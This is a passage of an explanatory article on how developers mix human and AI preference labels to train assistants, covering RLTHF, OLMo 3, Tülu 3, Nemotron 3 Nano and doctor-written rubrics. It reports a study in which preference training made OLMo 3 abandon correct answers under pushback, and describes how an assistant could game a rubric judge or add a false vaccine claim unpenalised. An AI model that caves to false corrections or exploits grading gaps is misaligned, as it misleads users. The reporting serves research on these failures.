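Fewer than 20 people did the human labeling. Together they produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, while the finished dataset has 26 million pairs.

### Sending only doubtful pairs to people

If AI labels are reliable for easy pairs, a developer can save human time for the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find the doubtful ones:

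1. A language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. If the scores strongly support a label, the method keeps it. If they strongly contradict it, the method reverses it.
4. People label the pairs that the reward model is most likely to have wrong but can't clearly reverse.
5. The reward model trains again on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

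Xu and colleagues report that this approach matched fully human labeling with 6 to 7% of the human work, on Anthropic's data and on summaries of Reddit posts. At $5 per judgment, the cost of human labeling for 100,000 pairs would fall from $500,000 to $30,000 to $35,000. The human labels used for comparison are noisy, since Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with the company's raters.

The method is weakest at catching errors that the AI makes confidently. Xu and colleagues have people check some pairs from the confident group, but these make up less than 0.1% of all pairs, or fewer than 100 in a dataset of 100,000. Checking so few may catch a general misunderstanding of the task but would easily miss a problem that affects only one subject.

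A second AI judge is a poor substitute for those checks. Rao and Callison-Burch studied Jev, a cheap model that outputs only probabilities. On its most confident errors, larger language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain judgments to one of these models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The study didn't test people as the second judge.

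A developer can also measure the judge's bias by having people label a random sample of all pairs, including those the judge is confident about. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines this bias as any difference between the AI's probability of preferring an answer and people's. If 60% of people prefer answers with a certain feature but the judge prefers them 80% of the time, a million AI labels will only give a more precise estimate of the 80%. Five hundred human labels have a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the 20-point gap.

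### What open developers do now

The Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, show how differently developers use human labels:

| Model | How the preferred answer is chosen | Human preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | An OpenAI model judges answers from a pool of models | None |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | In 125,000 pairs, a large model's answer automatically beats a small model's. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 is the judge. A further 10,000 are synthetic conversations | None |
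| Nemotron 3 Nano | An AI judge trained partly on human labels | HelpSteer3 and some of Arena's votes |

The first half of OLMo 3's data uses delta learning, the method that Geng and colleagues tested, so neither a person nor an AI judge compares the answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), earlier work treated preference training mainly as a way to match human values. The OLMo team also used it to improve reasoning, where a reliable difference in quality between two answers may matter more than which one people prefer.

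Labels made this way can still teach unwanted habits. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 on factual questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

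The large model, whose answers were always preferred, was 22.5 times as likely to give in as the small one. When the researchers trained only on these pairs, the rate rose to 35%, and when they reversed the labels, it fell to 0.6%. Yet only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a factual correction by the user, and none rewarded a model for abandoning a correct answer. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 suspicious examples with little effect, because the signal was spread across the dataset. A person checking these labels one at a time would probably have approved them.

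The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged raised the rate much less, and Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in after training on AI-judged answers. The problem seems to come mainly from always pairing the same two models, which lets the assistant learn every difference between them.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA still used human preferences, but indirectly, to train a large Qwen model as a judge. The training data combined human labels for general quality with synthetic data for safety. The judge first reasons about two answers, then scores each from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). It loses one point for each point of difference between its values and the recorded ones, and ten points for a badly formatted reply. If the recorded scores are 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gives scores of 3 and 2 with a ranking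 of 3, its reward is −2.

The trained judge then evaluated Nemotron's answers. Nemotron generated 16 answers to each prompt, which could form 120 pairs. To save computing time, NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbors, which took 16 comparisons per prompt. With 128 prompts, each training step needed 2,048 comparisons. At $5 per comparison, human raters would have cost more than $10,000 per step, and training would have had to wait for their ratings.

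### From a doctor's criteria to a training reward

Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, instead of judging each answer themselves. An AI judge then applies the rubric to as many answers as training requires. Developers use rubrics for training and for benchmarks such as OpenAI's HealthBench, which tests chatbots' replies about health.

As a hypothetical example, a doctor writes four criteria for a parent's question about a small child with a fever:

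| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | 5 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to find the right dose of a suitable medicine | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Uses words a parent will understand | 2 | Met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −6 | Not met | Met |

An AI judge checks each answer against each criterion. A program adds up the points and divides by 10, the highest possible total, giving A a reward of 0.7 and B a reward of 0.4. If two more answers get 1.0 and 0.3, the average of the four is 0.6. GRPO then makes the assistant more likely to write answers like the two that scored above average and less likely to write answers like the two that scored below it.

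A rubric that takes a doctor half an hour to write costs $50 at $100 an hour, or half a cent per answer if training uses it to grade 10,000 answers. The rubric also gives the reason for each reward, which a comparison doesn't.

But the reward depends on how the judge applies the criteria. If B calls the medicine by its chemical name, acetylsalicylic acid, and the judge doesn't recognize it as aspirin, B's reward rises from 0.4 to 1.0. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, three language models matched the human majority 70% to 80% of the time on a sample of HealthBench criteria. If errors are independent, even a judge that is right 80% of the time would get all four of the doctor's criteria right only about 40% of the time. Stronger judges may do better, but to check this, a developer needs doctors to judge some of the answers themselves.

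The score also can't reflect anything the doctor left out of the rubric, so an assistant could meet all three positive criteria and add a false claim about vaccines without losing a point.

### What people still do

As AI systems take over ordinary comparisons, people spend more time setting the tasks and standards. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, apart from preferences, developers now use human data mainly for prompts and for difficult tasks at the limit of what models can do. Workers' accounts and research projects show several kinds of work:

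| Work | What the person supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | A problem that the model fails, with a checked answer | Mathematicians on Outlier |
| Rubrics | Criteria for a good answer | The former journalist Katya, at Mercor |
| Expert grading | Scores that require knowledge of the subject | Scientists who score AI-written hypotheses |
| Checking AI labels | Corrections and a trusted test set | Skywork's annotators |
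| Safety judgments | Decisions about harmful or disputed requests | PLLuM's specially trained raters |
| Taste | A record of one person's preferences | Two researchers who each rated 2,000 research ideas |

The table shows what people do but not how many work on each task. Some examples come from academic projects, whose participants may not have been paid per judgment, or paid at all.

The scientists' scores come from *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which used them to train a reward model and test AI judges. *TIGER* trained a separate reward model for each of the two researchers. Merging their ratings would have hidden any difference in taste, which the project was designed to capture.

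A reward model trained on Arena's votes did badly on safety questions, which shows that people's choices are not automatically the right standard. A developer therefore has to decide which requests the assistant should refuse before asking people or an AI judge to apply that decision.

### Are human comparisons becoming marginal?

The argument that AI labels can replace human ones rests mainly on open models. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were trained without human preference labels, and a program can check the final answers to many mathematics and programming tasks. AI judges cost a fraction of a cent per judgment and can predict a group's average opinion better than one of its members can. Human raters working without tools improved Skywork's reward model only slightly more than AI raters did.

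The opposing argument is that AI labels still depend partly on human judgment. NVIDIA trained its judge on human choices, and Skywork's labels improved most when people guided the labeling. Hossain and colleagues needed trusted labels to measure the errors that AI judges share. OLMo 3's team used GPT-4.1 instead of hiring raters to compare answers, but GPT-4.1's developer had trained earlier assistants on human comparisons. Human judgments may therefore have influenced OLMo 3 indirectly without appearing in its dataset.

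Human labels can be a small share of the total and still have a large influence. If 100,000 human comparisons train a judge that then labels 10 million pairs, people supply about 1% of the labels but may determine most of what the judge rewards. How much a developer still needs human labels depends on the task. For a calculation or a computer program, checking whether the result is correct can replace human judgment. For humor, tact or political balance, a developer that wants to know what people prefer still has to ask some of them.

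*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the exact balance of human and AI preference data used for the leading companies' models is unknown. Published spending totals don't show this balance, and neither do open models, none of which comes with both its full human preference data and its collection methods. To compare companies, outsiders would need to know how many human comparisons each one collects, who makes them, and whether they are used to train the assistant, to train an AI judge or only to test one.
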